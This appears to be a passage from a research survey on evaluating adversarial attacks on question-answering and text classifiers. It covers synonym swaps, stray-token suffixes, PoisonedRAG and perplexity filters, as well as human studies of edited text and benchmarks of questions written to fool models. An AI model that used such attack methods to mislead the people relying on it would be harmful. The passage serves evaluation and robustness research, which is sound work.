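SAFER made the model much less oversensitive but somewhat more undersensitive. The same happened with RoBERTa, another model, and on a second task, recognising duplicate questions. This trade-off can be avoided. A2T reduced oversensitivity with almost no change in the antonym result on the first task, and it improved both results for BERT on duplicate questions. Balanced training, which teaches the model to separate antonyms from the original text, also improved both, though it protected less against synonyms than SAFER did.

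Part of the trade-off may come from poor synonyms. Chen and colleagues chose synonyms with similar word vectors, but opposites such as "hot" and "cold" can also have similar vectors. If the lists contained opposites, SAFER trained the model to ignore the same changes that the antonym attack makes.

Welbl and colleagues trained in the other direction, against undersensitivity. The table gives their results for BERT on SQuAD 2.0.

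| Training | Name-swap attack succeeds | F1, answerable questions | F1, unanswerable questions | F1, all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 54.7% | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| With random name swaps | 18.9% | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| With successful attacks | 28.3% | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

Random name swaps gave the best protection without lowering the overall score, but the model lost almost five points on answerable questions and gained about as much on unanswerable ones, apparently because it had become more likely to reply "no answer". On NewsQA, the same training roughly halved the attack's success without lowering the score on answerable questions. A loss on answerable questions is not quite the same as oversensitivity, which has to be tested with paraphrases. AddSent doesn't test for it because it leaves the question unchanged.

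Training for reasoning, however, seems to make newer models abstain less often. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. Accuracy on answerable problems rose, but abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even in mathematics and science. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. An instruction describing when to abstain made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often, without making them refuse many more answerable questions.

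## Fluency and human judgement

The "quality" of an edited text covers at least four properties, though papers often treat it as one. For example, "Who built the monks?", a question produced by a word swap in Welbl and colleagues' attack, is grammatical but makes no sense.

Grammaticality means that the text follows the rules of the language. Fluency is broader and includes how natural the text sounds as a whole. Non-suspicion means that a reader can't tell that someone has altered the text. None of these guarantees that a person can still answer the question. The table shows how edits of the observatory question can meet some of these criteria and fail others, assuming the question appears in a printed exam.

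| Edited question | Grammatical | Fluent | Unsuspicious | A person can answer it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In what year did the observatory open? | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The founding of the observatory was an event of what year? | yes | no | no | yes |
| In what year were the observatory founded? | no | nearly | yes | yes |
| Yo, when did they set up the observatory? | yes | yes | no | yes |

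The version with "were" looks like an ordinary misprint, so few readers would suspect an attack. "Yo" would raise no suspicion in a chat window, but it's out of place in an exam. Morris and colleagues likewise note that some sentences would suit a kindergartner's homework but not an academic paper.

### Perplexity

Researchers often estimate fluency with perplexity. A language model goes through the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text x of n tokens,

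$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. More ordinary wording usually has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity is good at detecting gibberish. *SECA* computes it with GPT-2, an early language model, and counts only the excess over 60 as an error, because prompts written by people are often slightly incoherent. The average error was 1.08 for the original exam questions and between 0.33 and 1.06 for the rewordings, depending on the target model. For GCG's gibberish, it was between 308 and 1,255.

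Smaller differences are harder to interpret, because perplexity also rises when correct wording is rare, as with unusual names, technical terms and words that became common after the model's training. These effects may be large. Sharma and colleagues used AutoDAN, an attack that swaps words for synonyms, against the small model Gemma-3-1B. The edited questions had a perplexity of 9,420 on ANAH-v2 and 133 on FaithEval. Differences between the original questions probably explain much of this gap. FaithEval questions are often several sentences long, which gives the language model more context, while ANAH-v2 includes short questions about obscure names, such as the purpose of the "Speicher Allgemeine". The results table has no perplexities for the original questions, so readers can't tell how much of either figure comes from the edit.

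Perplexity also doesn't detect changes in meaning, because it is calculated from one text without comparing it to the original. "What is the value of p in 24 = 3p?" is about as ordinary as the same question with 2p. Case B, which asks when the observatory opened, would pass a perplexity check as easily as the original question.

Comparing the edited text with the original solves part of the problem. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, did this for attacks on sentiment classifiers, which label reviews as positive or negative. They score a sentence s by its probability under a language model, adjusted for its length |s|:

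$$\text{acceptability}(s) = \frac{\log P(s)}{\left(\frac{5 + |s|}{5 + 1}\right)^{0.8}}$$

The denominator reduces the penalty for length. Taking the difference between the scores of the edited and original texts then gives a rare name that occurs in both much less influence.

Xu and colleagues first tried a BERT model trained to recognise acceptable sentences, but it rated word salad as very acceptable. The score they used instead can fail too. Against one classifier, the attack DeepFool produced reviews that shared almost no word sequences with the originals (a BLEU of 2.9 out of 100). They describe this attack's output as incoherent, yet it scored 0.5 points better than the original reviews. They still call the score a solid measure of fluency because it agreed with human ratings, but those ratings covered three attacks other than DeepFool.

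### Two human studies of edited reviews

Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge texts from three attacks, including TextFooler, the synonym attack that Cao and colleagues compared with TASA. They tested each attack at two strengths, which on Yelp reviews reduced the classifier's accuracy to about 90% and 70%. They used 50 edited texts for each attack at each strength, plus 50 unedited texts for comparison. Workers had to pass a quiz and keep answering at least 80% of the control questions correctly.

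On short Yelp reviews, only TextFooler produced good paraphrases, although HotFlip, which replaces the words that most affect the classifier's error, had BLEU scores of 80 or higher. Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacks partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment of the review. If an attack replaces "amazing" with "awful" and the classifier changes its label, the classifier has worked correctly.

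Their evidence on how this varies with attack strength is less clear. They say that all the attacks preserve the original sentiment less well as they become stronger, but they also observed that HotFlip and TextFooler preserved it better at the higher strength. With 50 texts, a share near one half has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so chance could explain this reversal.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger study, also on sentiment classification. They used nine attacks that replace or insert words in film and service reviews of up to 50 words, and kept only the edits that had fooled the classifier. Each of the 378 participants completed three tasks:

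1. They read five edited and five unedited texts, one at a time. They gave the sentiment, judged the grammar and clarity, and guessed whether a person had written the text or a computer had altered it.
2. They read four more edited texts, with the number of altered words given, and tried to identify those words.
3. They saw the same four texts beside the originals and judged whether the edits had added grammar errors or preserved the meaning.

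The table gives results for four of the attacks, all nine together, and the unedited texts. Clarity runs from 1 to 4.

| | Readers gave the original label | Readers thought it was altered | Clarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.60 |
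| Unedited texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 |

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants would put 28% of the edited texts in a different class from the original. Participants also disagreed with the recorded label for 11% of the unedited texts, so the edits account for only about 17 of those 28 percentage points.

BAE and Kuleshov show why one quality score isn't enough. Readers were less suspicious of BAE's texts than of Kuleshov's, but much less likely to give them the original label. A researcher who chose attacks by how little suspicion they raised would prefer BAE, although many of its successes probably changed the sentiment of the text.

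The percentages don't carry over to QA. The sentiment of a review usually depends on many words, so it can stay the same when one is removed. But an answer often depends on a single fact, and an edit can remove that fact while hardly affecting the tone of the passage.

One of the study's conclusions probably rests on a mistake. Dyrmishi and colleagues say that readers were more suspicious of texts without grammar errors than of texts with them, and conclude that grammar does not explain suspicion. But the questionnaire asked whether the text respected grammar rules. Readers thought a computer had altered 44.6% of the texts marked "yes" and 73.0% of those marked "no". If the answers are taken literally, readers were more suspicious of ungrammatical texts, as one would expect. The researchers seem to have read "yes" as a report of errors.

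The same reversal would explain two other odd results. Readers supposedly found fewer grammar errors as the number of altered words rose, while an automatic checker found more. Also, the attacks with the highest error percentages in the first task tended to have the lowest in the third, where readers saw both versions (the correlation across the nine attacks is about −0.91).

This problem does not affect the third task, which asked directly about added errors. Readers found added errors in 40.6% of the edited texts, whereas the automatic checker found errors of any kind in 17.7%. Readers may have counted odd word choices as grammar errors, so the gap doesn't prove that the checker missed that many real errors. Morris and colleagues prefer automatic checks because grammar follows rules, but Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that such checks can't replace people.

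### The question that judges answer

The wording of the question put to human judges can decide whether an edit passes. Many studies ask people how similar two texts are. Morris and colleagues object that people may call two sentences similar because only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. Changing "founded" to "funded" in "In what year was the observatory founded?" removes one letter, so a judge could rate the two versions as very similar and still say that their meanings differ. When Morris and colleagues asked directly whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, their judges were on average unsure.

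A more direct test for QA is to have people answer the edited question, as Jia and Liang did for AddSent. This measures whether the edit preserves the answer, without requiring anyone to decide what counts as the same meaning.

Judges also need to see the original text to decide whether an edit added an error or changed the meaning. If they see only the edited text, they may blame the attack for errors that were already there, so the study also needs ratings of unedited texts. But judges who have seen both versions can't test non-suspicion, because they know what changed. They may also understand an unclear question only because they remember the clear one. Someone who has just read "founded" might take "open" in case B to mean the same thing and answer 1911. Dyrmishi and colleagues avoided these problems in their first task by never showing a participant both versions of a text.

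Asking people to rate a text and asking them whether it was altered can also lead to different conclusions. Crowdworkers in the study by Xu and colleagues rated TextFooler's output at the higher strength as slightly more natural than the unedited texts. Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues thought that a computer had altered 61.5% of TextFooler's texts. The studies used different classifiers and settings, so the question asked is only one possible reason for the difference. But a text can read well and still contain one word that reveals the change, particularly to readers who know that a program may have replaced some words.

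This warning probably makes people more suspicious than they are in ordinary reading. Participants thought that a computer had altered 21.4% of the unedited texts, so the 60.3% for edited texts is hard to interpret alone. Since each participant saw equal numbers of both kinds, about 69% of the guesses were right, compared with 50% for random guessing. Morris and colleagues found almost the same accuracy for TextFooler.

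### What a report of human judgements needs

Readers need to know how many people judged each text as well as how many took part. The 378 participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues read 14 texts each and more than 3,000 between them, so each text had fewer than two readers on average. This gives good averages for each attack but can't settle whether a particular edit was valid.

How often judges notice edits can also depend on their proficiency in English. In the same study, people with professional proficiency recognised 64.6% of the edited texts as altered, compared with 54.8% and 57.0% in the other two groups, one of which consisted of native or bilingual speakers.

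Agreement between judges shows how well defined the task is. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, the two annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 on whether an answer was a hallucination but only 0.63 on whether two questions were equivalent. The LLM judge agreed with the annotators about equivalence roughly as well as they agreed with each other (kappas of 0.68 and 0.64). A much higher kappa for the judge would be hard to interpret when people disagree this often.

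Researchers should also state whether the sample includes failed attacks. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20 of 100 questions and leaves the other 80 unchanged. If people find 8 of the 20 edited questions and 76 of the 80 unchanged ones natural, the attack's naturalness is 84% across all 100 questions but 40% across the successes. Xu and colleagues therefore compute word overlap and fluency only for texts that fooled the classifier.

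Not every study limits its fluency measurements to successful attacks. On financial questions, Sharma and colleagues report a perplexity of 251 for AutoDAN's edits against the model Qwen3-4B, although none of those attacks succeeded. Their perplexities must therefore include failed edits.

Recent QA studies have often used human checks for properties other than fluency. In *SECA* and the study by Sharma and colleagues, people checked equivalence and hallucination, but fluency was measured only by perplexity. The evidence that people would find these questions natural is therefore weaker than the evidence that they mean the same as the originals.

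### Whether an attack has to be fluent

*SECA* gives the main argument for requiring fluency. If a model fails only when the prompt contains nonsense, the failure is weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary questions. *SECA* compares this with attacks on images, where the altered picture should still look natural. Its definition of a realistic attack therefore requires coherence as well as equivalence.

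Dyrmishi and colleagues give a different reason why fluency matters. Fake news and phishing messages must get past an automatic filter and then convince a reader. An altered message that reads strangely may get past the filter but fail to convince the reader.

The opposing argument is that many attackers don't need to convince a human reader. Morris and colleagues cite Gilmer and colleagues (2018), who described constraints that suit different real situations. The readers of a pirated PDF, for instance, don't mind visible changes. Yangyi Chen, Hongcheng Gao and colleagues ask in the title of a 2022 paper why adversarial perturbations should be imperceptible.

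Whether an adversarial text needs to be fluent depends largely on who writes it and who relies on the answer. Someone who types gibberish into a QA system and gets a false date is mostly misleading themselves. In the *PoisonedRAG* attack, the attacker writes the documents and another person gets the answer, perhaps without ever reading them, so awkward prose does little to hinder the attack. The operator could filter out text with high perplexity, but then the attacker only has to get past the filter, not convince a human reader.

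The argument from ordinary use is sound, but it supports requiring questions to be realistic rather than fluent. People type "observatory founded when" and make spelling mistakes. *SECA* notes that a few typos can make a sentence incoherent even though people still understand it, and uses such cases to justify a separate coherence requirement. Yet a model that fails on common typos will fail in ordinary use. To learn about ordinary use, it would be better to check whether people send questions like the edited one.

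### A stray letter and an irrelevant sentence

SRA, one of the attacks that Sharma and colleagues tested, adds up to three tokens to the end of the unchanged question. They count the result as semantically equivalent because the suffix adds no task content or assumptions. In one example, the attack adds the letter "A" after a question about the suspected cause of an earthquake. Llama-3.2-1B, which had named the right geological fault before the edit, now continues the letter as a multiple-choice list, generates options B, C and D, and picks D, which is wrong.

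SRA had the highest success rate in 12 of the 15 combinations of open model and dataset, reaching 81.5% for Llama-3.2-3B on FaithEval. It also had the lowest perplexity in 13 of them, and Sharma and colleagues describe its questions as coherent and natural.

Perplexity is poor evidence for that description, because it averages over all the tokens. Suppose that a question has 30 tokens and a perplexity of 20, and that the language model gives a stray final letter a probability of 1 in 1,000. The new perplexity is

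$$\exp\left(\frac{30 \ln 20 + \ln 1000}{31}\right) \approx 22.7$$

This is far below the limit of 60 in *SECA*, although any careful reader would notice the letter.

The claim of equivalence is more defensible. A person would ignore the "A" and answer the question, so the model has made a real error. But a lone letter after a question can suggest that answer options follow, and the model in the example responded to that suggestion. An LLM-based classifier labelled 27.1% of SRA's failures as failures to follow the task, compared with 8.3% to 16.0% for the other attacks on the open models. Sharma and colleagues say that SRA is not strictly comparable with attacks that reword the question, and include it as a test of sensitivity to small additions.

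Irrelevant sentences create almost the opposite problem. *CatAttack* (2025) adds them to mathematics questions. For example, an attacker could add "The shop also sells umbrellas" to the earlier question about Ana's 3 boxes of 12 pens without changing the answer, 36.

| | Stray letter after a question | Irrelevant sentence in a problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical and fluent | no | yes |
| A person can still answer | yes | yes |
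| Adds no new information | yes, if the letter has no meaning | no |

A fluency requirement would accept the umbrellas and reject the letter, while the equivalence rules do the reverse. *SECA*'s rule against new information excludes the umbrellas and would also exclude the vase in MASTER's problem. The judge's instructions in the study by Sharma and colleagues also reject irrelevant information. A study that required both fluency and equivalence would count neither edit, even though each leaves the correct answer unchanged.

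Both edits may be relevant to ordinary use, because people sometimes copy a question from a quiz along with the first letter of its options, and real problems often contain details that don't matter. But a search that keeps the most damaging letter or sentence can only find possible failures and can't measure how often they happen. To estimate their frequency, a researcher could add letters and sentences from real user questions without first checking which ones make the model fail.

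## Questions written by people to defeat a model

An attacker can also do without an original question. A person writes a new one, and it succeeds if the model answers it wrongly and other people answer it correctly. Let p be the passage, if there is one, q the new question and a the answer that its writer records. With F for the model and h for a careful human reader, the condition is

$$F(p, q) \neq a \quad \text{and} \quad h(p, q) = a$$

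Semantic equivalence does not apply to a new question, because there is no earlier text for it to match. Only the second half of the condition is left to separate a model's error from a bad question. It matters more here than when an attacker edits a question, because the person who supplies the answer also wants the model to give a different one. An edited SQuAD question starts with a gold answer from someone who had no interest in making a model fail.

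Suppose a writer reads the observatory passage, asks "When did the observatory start work?" and records 1914 as the answer, because an observatory needs a telescope. The model answers 1911. This attack isn't a success, because other readers would probably split between the two dates. It would be a success if the question were "When did Lindqvist's observatory get its telescope?" and the model still answered 1911.

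### Quiz writers who see the model's evidence

*Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) recruited writers from Quizbowl, an academic quiz competition. A Quizbowl question is a paragraph of clues that get easier as it goes on. Players have no passage to consult, and they interrupt as soon as they know the answer.

The writers worked in an interface that showed the model's top five guesses and highlighted the words that most influenced them. In one example, the answer is Johannes Brahms. The writer's clue first names Karl Ferdinand Pohl, and the model answers correctly. The writer notices that Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page. When the writer replaces the name in the clue with Pohl's job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, the model guesses Chopin.

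115 writers produced 1,213 questions, 807 against a search-based model and 406 against a neural network. Writers could give up and submit a question that the model answered correctly, so the set may include failed attacks. The evidence of success comes from comparing the model's accuracy on these questions with its accuracy on ordinary ones.

Intermediate and expert players answered 60 of the new questions and 60 from a national high school championship. They got 89.7% of the new questions right and 84.2% of the championship ones, a difference that chance could explain, and they answered the new ones earlier. The accuracy of a third model, which the writers never saw, fell from 54.1% on ordinary questions to 32.4% on those from the first round of writing. In a live match on the new questions, a human team beat the best Quizbowl system of the time 300–30. That system had beaten a comparable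 team 475–200 on ordinary questions.

This is good evidence that the questions were harder for models without being harder for people. But the people were quiz players, and most readers would presumably do much worse.

### *Beat the AI* and its F1 threshold

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to reading comprehension in *Beat the AI*. A crowdworker reads a passage, writes a question and highlights the answer. The model also answers the question, and a program computes the F1 score between the two answers. If the score is above 40%, the model wins and the worker has to try again.

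The threshold allows for small differences in wording. If the worker highlights "New York" and the model answers "New York City", F1 is 0.8 and the model wins. But a defensible answer can also fall below the threshold. If the worker highlights "1911" and the model highlights the whole sentence "Mara Lindqvist founded the Halden observatory in 1911", F1 is only 0.22. Such cases were probably not common, because the models' average F1 on the questions that beat them was between 0.05 and 0.06.

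Bartolo and colleagues collected three sets of 12,000 questions, each against a different model trained on SQuAD. The models, from weakest to strongest, were BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. The workers' questions beat them 59.4%, 47.1% and 44.0% of the time, respectively.

Three other people then tried to answer each question in the validation and test portions. A question counted as answerable if at least one of them matched the writer's answer, and 88%, 85% and 83% of the questions passed. This lenient rule keeps a question even if two of the three people disagree with the writer. The human scores in the table are stricter because they use one randomly chosen person per question. All figures in the table are average F1, and the model scores come from copies newly trained on SQuAD with different random seeds.

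| | SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiDAF | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BERT | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| People | not given | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

(Another table in the paper gives BERT 29.4 instead of 35.9 on the questions written against it.)

People also score lower on these questions, and their scores drop further when the questions were written to beat a stronger model. Some of the questions are therefore hard or unclear for anyone. Still, people outscore RoBERTa by 47 points on the questions written to beat it, a gap far too large for bad questions alone to explain.

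When RoBERTa, a newer model than BiDAF, also trained on questions from all three sets, its F1 on the questions written against BiDAF rose to 74.1, close to the human score of 78.5. Bartolo and colleagues warn that sets built with weak models can become outdated.

### AdvScore

In *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) propose AdvScore, a measure of how far a set of questions still favours people over models. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. The theory gives each person or model a skill β, and each question a difficulty θ and a discriminability γ, which says how sharply the question separates strong from weak answerers. The probability of a correct answer is

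$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(\gamma(\beta - \theta)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A program estimates all these values from a record of who answered what correctly. AdvScore then combines three quantities for each question:

- The margin μ is the probability that a skilled person answers correctly minus the same probability for a skilled model. "Skilled" means the average skill of those who are above the mean of their own group.
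- The disagreement δ is the average deviation among the most skilled people's probabilities of answering correctly. Its purpose is to penalise ambiguous questions.
- The discriminability bonus κ lies between 0 and 1. The paper defines it by an integral, which for this model works out as κ = 1 − e^(−γ).

$$\text{AdvScore} = \frac{\mu}{1 + \delta}\,(1 + \kappa)$$

A set's score is the average over its questions. A positive score means skilled people do better than skilled models, and a negative one means the reverse.

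Sung and colleagues used ten models released up to 2024 to score four datasets. The first, TrickMe, came from Wallace and colleagues. FM2 contains claims to judge true or false, and Bamboogle contains two-step general knowledge questions. Sung and colleagues created the fourth, AdvQA. Trivia experts wrote 399 questions for it, and 182 remained after editing and checks. One asks for the president of the country that the second letter of "BRICS" stands for. People answered "Putin", and GPT-4 answered "Russia".

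| Set | AdvScore | Margin μ | Disagreement δ | Bonus κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

The ranking depends partly on who answered the questions. AdvQA's human answerers included eight teams of three or four trivia experts, while Bamboogle's were crowdworkers. When asked who directed the highest-grossing film, one crowdworker answered "No idea". Bamboogle's score might well have been positive instead of negative if trivia experts had answered its questions.

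The penalty for ambiguity doesn't seem to work as intended either. According to the paper, an ambiguous question has a γ close to 0, because skill doesn't help with it. The formula then gives every expert a probability close to 0.5. These probabilities hardly differ, so δ is close to 0 and there is almost no penalty. The published averages fit this reading, since δ is lowest in the set with the lowest κ and highest in the two sets with the highest κ. AdvScore still gives ambiguous questions a low score, but it does so because the margin also shrinks towards 0 when γ does.

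### How the score falls as models improve

A question's AdvScore can change even if its wording and the human answers stay the same. For example, a question might have θ = 0 and γ = 1, with skilled people at β = 1 and no disagreement.

| Skill of the models | Human probability | Model probability | AdvScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 | −0.24 |

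Sung and colleagues recomputed the scores for each year from 2020 to 2024, adding the models released that year. TrickMe had the highest score in 2020 and then fell sharply, although it was still positive in 2024. Bamboogle and FM2 have had negative scores since 2022. AdvQA's score fell least. The newest models tested were GPT-4, Llama 3 and their contemporaries. Much stronger models have appeared since, so TrickMe's score of 0.13 applies only to the models available in 2024.

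A set with a negative score can still be useful. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) deliberately uses both questions that favour people and questions that favour AI to study when people should rely on a model's answer.

### Ambiguous and obscure questions

A writer can easily make a model fail by asking a question with more than one defensible answer. Even careful writers sometimes do this by accident, and keeping only the questions that beat the model raises the share of faulty ones. Suppose that 5% of all new questions are faulty, that the model is always marked wrong on these, and that it also fails 20% of the sound ones. Then faulty questions make up 21% of the successful attacks. If a better model fails only 5% of the sound questions, faulty ones make up 51%, so the human check matters more as models improve.

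The evidence supports this, though most of it is indirect. The share of answerable questions in *Beat the AI* fell as the models got stronger, but harder questions would have the same effect. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used existing test sets, two of them for multiple-choice QA, instead of having people write questions, and removed the examples that were easy for a model. The remaining examples were disproportionately ones on which human annotators disagreed.

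Researchers can check these questions by having other people answer them and discarding those that fail the check. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which collected examples of entailment in a similar way, also acknowledges that writing examples to defeat a model requires a verification step. A stricter check gives stronger evidence that a question has a single correct answer. One match out of three is weak evidence, and even unanimous agreement can mislead. If a question asks for the capital of Georgia, a panel of Americans might all answer "Atlanta". A model that answered "Tbilisi" would then count as beaten, although its answer is just as good.

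Obscurity is a separate concern, because even a question with exactly one right answer can be obscure. It matters less in reading comprehension, where the passage supplies the facts, but it could matter a good deal in quizzes. About 26% of the questions that Wallace and colleagues sampled used clues that the models had never seen, such as a critic's remark about the price of a dozen eggs in a play by Lillian Hellman. A model that misses such a clue lacks a fact but has not necessarily misunderstood the question.

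But obscure clues can't explain the whole result. The answers were almost as common in the training data as the answers to ordinary questions, with an average of 14.9 earlier questions per answer compared with 16.9 for ordinary questions. Paraphrases of familiar clues made up 38% of the sample, more than new clues did. The players also found the questions no harder than usual.

People and models differ in what they find hard, so a question's subject is not a reliable guide to whether the question is obscure. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives a Japanese quiz question, with the answer "lantern", that 67% of people got right and GPT-4o often got wrong. In a pilot comparison, *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that people did gradually worse as questions became more difficult, while models did about equally badly on easy and difficult questions in the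 topics where they were weak. Researchers therefore have to measure human accuracy by having people answer the actual questions, and they should report whether those people were experts.

### Success against one model

The formula at the start of this section contains a particular model F, and a question that beats one model may not beat another, or even a second copy of the same one. The models that the crowdworkers faced in *Beat the AI* had an exact match of 0 on the test questions, by design. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model on the same data with a new random seed, exact match rose to between 11.6% and 18.9%, so that share of the apparent difficulty was specific to the original training run.

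Transfer can also work in only one direction. In the second round of *Trick Me If You Can*, questions written against the search-based model also fooled the neural ones, but those written against the neural network hardly affected the search-based model. Wallace and colleagues suggest this is because an unfamiliar clue has little effect on a search but can lead a neural network to a wrong answer.

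The best controlled evidence comes from Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write ordinary questions or to try to fool a model, with the same 40% threshold. The table shows exact match in percent for models not trained on any of the new questions.

| | Ordinary new questions | Random sample of attempts to fool BERT | Attempts that fooled BERT |
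| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 32.5 | 29.6 | 0.0 |
| RoBERTa | 32.7 | 28.6 | 7.3 |

Trying to fool BERT made the questions only slightly harder on average. Nearly all the difficulty came from keeping only the questions that fooled it. If BERT's failures had been specific to BERT, RoBERTa would have scored about 29% on those questions too. It scored 7.3%, so most of the difficulty transferred to RoBERTa.

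Faulty questions also transfer, however, because when the gold answer is wrong, any model's correct answer is marked wrong. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check only about a fifth of the questions. Faulty questions are less likely to explain the results in *Beat the AI*, because all its test questions had passed a human check. On the questions written to defeat BERT, RoBERTa's F1 was 43.5, about half its SQuAD score, while people scored 76.9.

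Even when difficulty transfers, the comparison between models may not be fair. RoBERTa did better than BERT on the questions written against BERT, but slightly worse on those written against RoBERTa. Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern across 18 models. Filtering with a stronger model lowered every model's score, but the ranking changed with the choice of filter, and the score of the model used as the filter fell disproportionately. Their smaller tests on questions written by people, including the *Beat the AI* sets, showed signs of the same effect.

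In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) are more critical, arguing that a collection of one model's failures leaves out whatever that model already does well. A new model can therefore get a high score by making different mistakes, which the set does not test for. This is a strong objection to ranking models on such a set, but a sound question that BERT got wrong is still a successful attack on BERT.

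Researchers can reduce the problem by having people write questions against several models at once, as Bartolo and colleagues suggest, and by testing on models that were not used in the writing. Bowman and Dahl would accept adversarial competitions that compare how hard it is to write valid questions against each of several systems. The rates at which workers beat BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa offer a rough version of this comparison. But those rates were recorded before the human check, so a competition would have to count only the questions that other people could answer.

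## Rules for combining the tests and their effect on results

Researchers who want a wrong answer, a preserved meaning and natural wording from the same attack have to combine several tests. They have done this in four ways:

1. They constrain the search. The attack considers only edits that pass the tests, so every wrong answer it finds counts as a success.
2. They apply a gate afterwards. The attack searches more freely, and the evaluator then discards successes whose edits fail a test. An equivalence gate discards edits that change the meaning.
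3. They report success and quality separately and leave the combining to the reader.
4. They merge success and quality into one score.

In an invented example, a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. An attack edits each question once and makes 500 of the 900 correct answers wrong. Careful readers find that 300 of those 500 edited questions keep their original meaning, and that 240 of the 300 are also fluent.

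| What counts as a success | Successes | Share of the 900 | Share of all 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answer becomes wrong | 500 | 55.6% | 50% |
| It becomes wrong and the edit is equivalent | 300 | 33.3% | 30% |
| It becomes wrong and the edit is equivalent and fluent | 240 | 26.7% | 24% |

The attack and the model are the same in every row, yet the success rate falls by more than half.

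A constrained search would probably give a different success rate from a gate, even with the same equivalence test. The gate discards the 200 successes that changed the meaning, whereas a constrained search would reject those edits during the search and keep looking. If it found equivalent edits that worked for 60 of those 200 questions, the success rate would be 360 out of 900, or 40%. The gated rate therefore understates how many questions have a damaging paraphrase. However, a constrained search also gets more chances to exploit the checker's mistakes, as in SECA.

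Separate success and equivalence rates can mislead a reader who tries to combine them. Suppose 500 of 900 edits fooled the model, and that 300 of those 500 and 360 of the other 400 were equivalent. A paper could then report a success rate of 55.6% and an equivalence rate of 73.3%. Multiplying the two gives 40.7%, but only 33.3% of the edits both fooled the model and were equivalent. From the two published rates alone, the true share could be anything from 28.9% to 55.6%. If the paper also gave the equivalence rate among the successes, which is 60%, readers could calculate the exact share.

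### A merged score from machine translation

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed a merged score for attacks on translation systems. An attack changes the source sentence x into x̂, and the system's translation changes from y_M to ŷ_M. The reference translation y comes from the dataset. Two similarity scores between 0 and 1 compare the two source sentences (s_src) and compare each translation with the reference (s_tgt). The relative damage to the translation is

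$$d_{\text{tgt}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{s_{\text{tgt}}(y, y_M) - s_{\text{tgt}}(y, \hat{y}_M)}{s_{\text{tgt}}(y, y_M)}\right)$$

and the merged score is

$$S = s_{\text{src}}(x, \hat{x}) + d_{\text{tgt}}$$

A score above 1 means the translation lost more meaning than the source sentence did. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both parts and using their sum only when someone needs a single number.

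They measured similarity with chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, because it agreed with human ratings better than BLEU and METEOR did. On French source sentences, its correlation with the ratings was 0.586, compared with 0.415 for BLEU and 0.440 for METEOR. They then compared three attacks that each change three words. The table gives each attack's average results for French-to-English translation on one model, with the sums added.

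| Allowed replacements | Source similarity | Damage to the translation | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| One of the ten nearest words in a vector space | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| The same word with letters swapped | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

The attack with no restriction does the most damage, but letter swaps get the best merged score because a sentence with typos stays closer to the original. Using chrF helps them, since a misspelled word still shares many characters with the correct one. Michel and colleagues acknowledge this possible advantage and report that neighbouring words ranked above letter swaps under METEOR for Czech and German, but not for French.

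The sum can also misclassify an attack on a single sentence. In one example, the attack turns "C'était en Juillet 1969" into "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969". A French reader would still understand it, but the translation changes from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969" and loses the month. The source similarity is only 0.54 and the measured damage is 0, so they sum to 0.54 and the paper lists the attack as unsuccessful.

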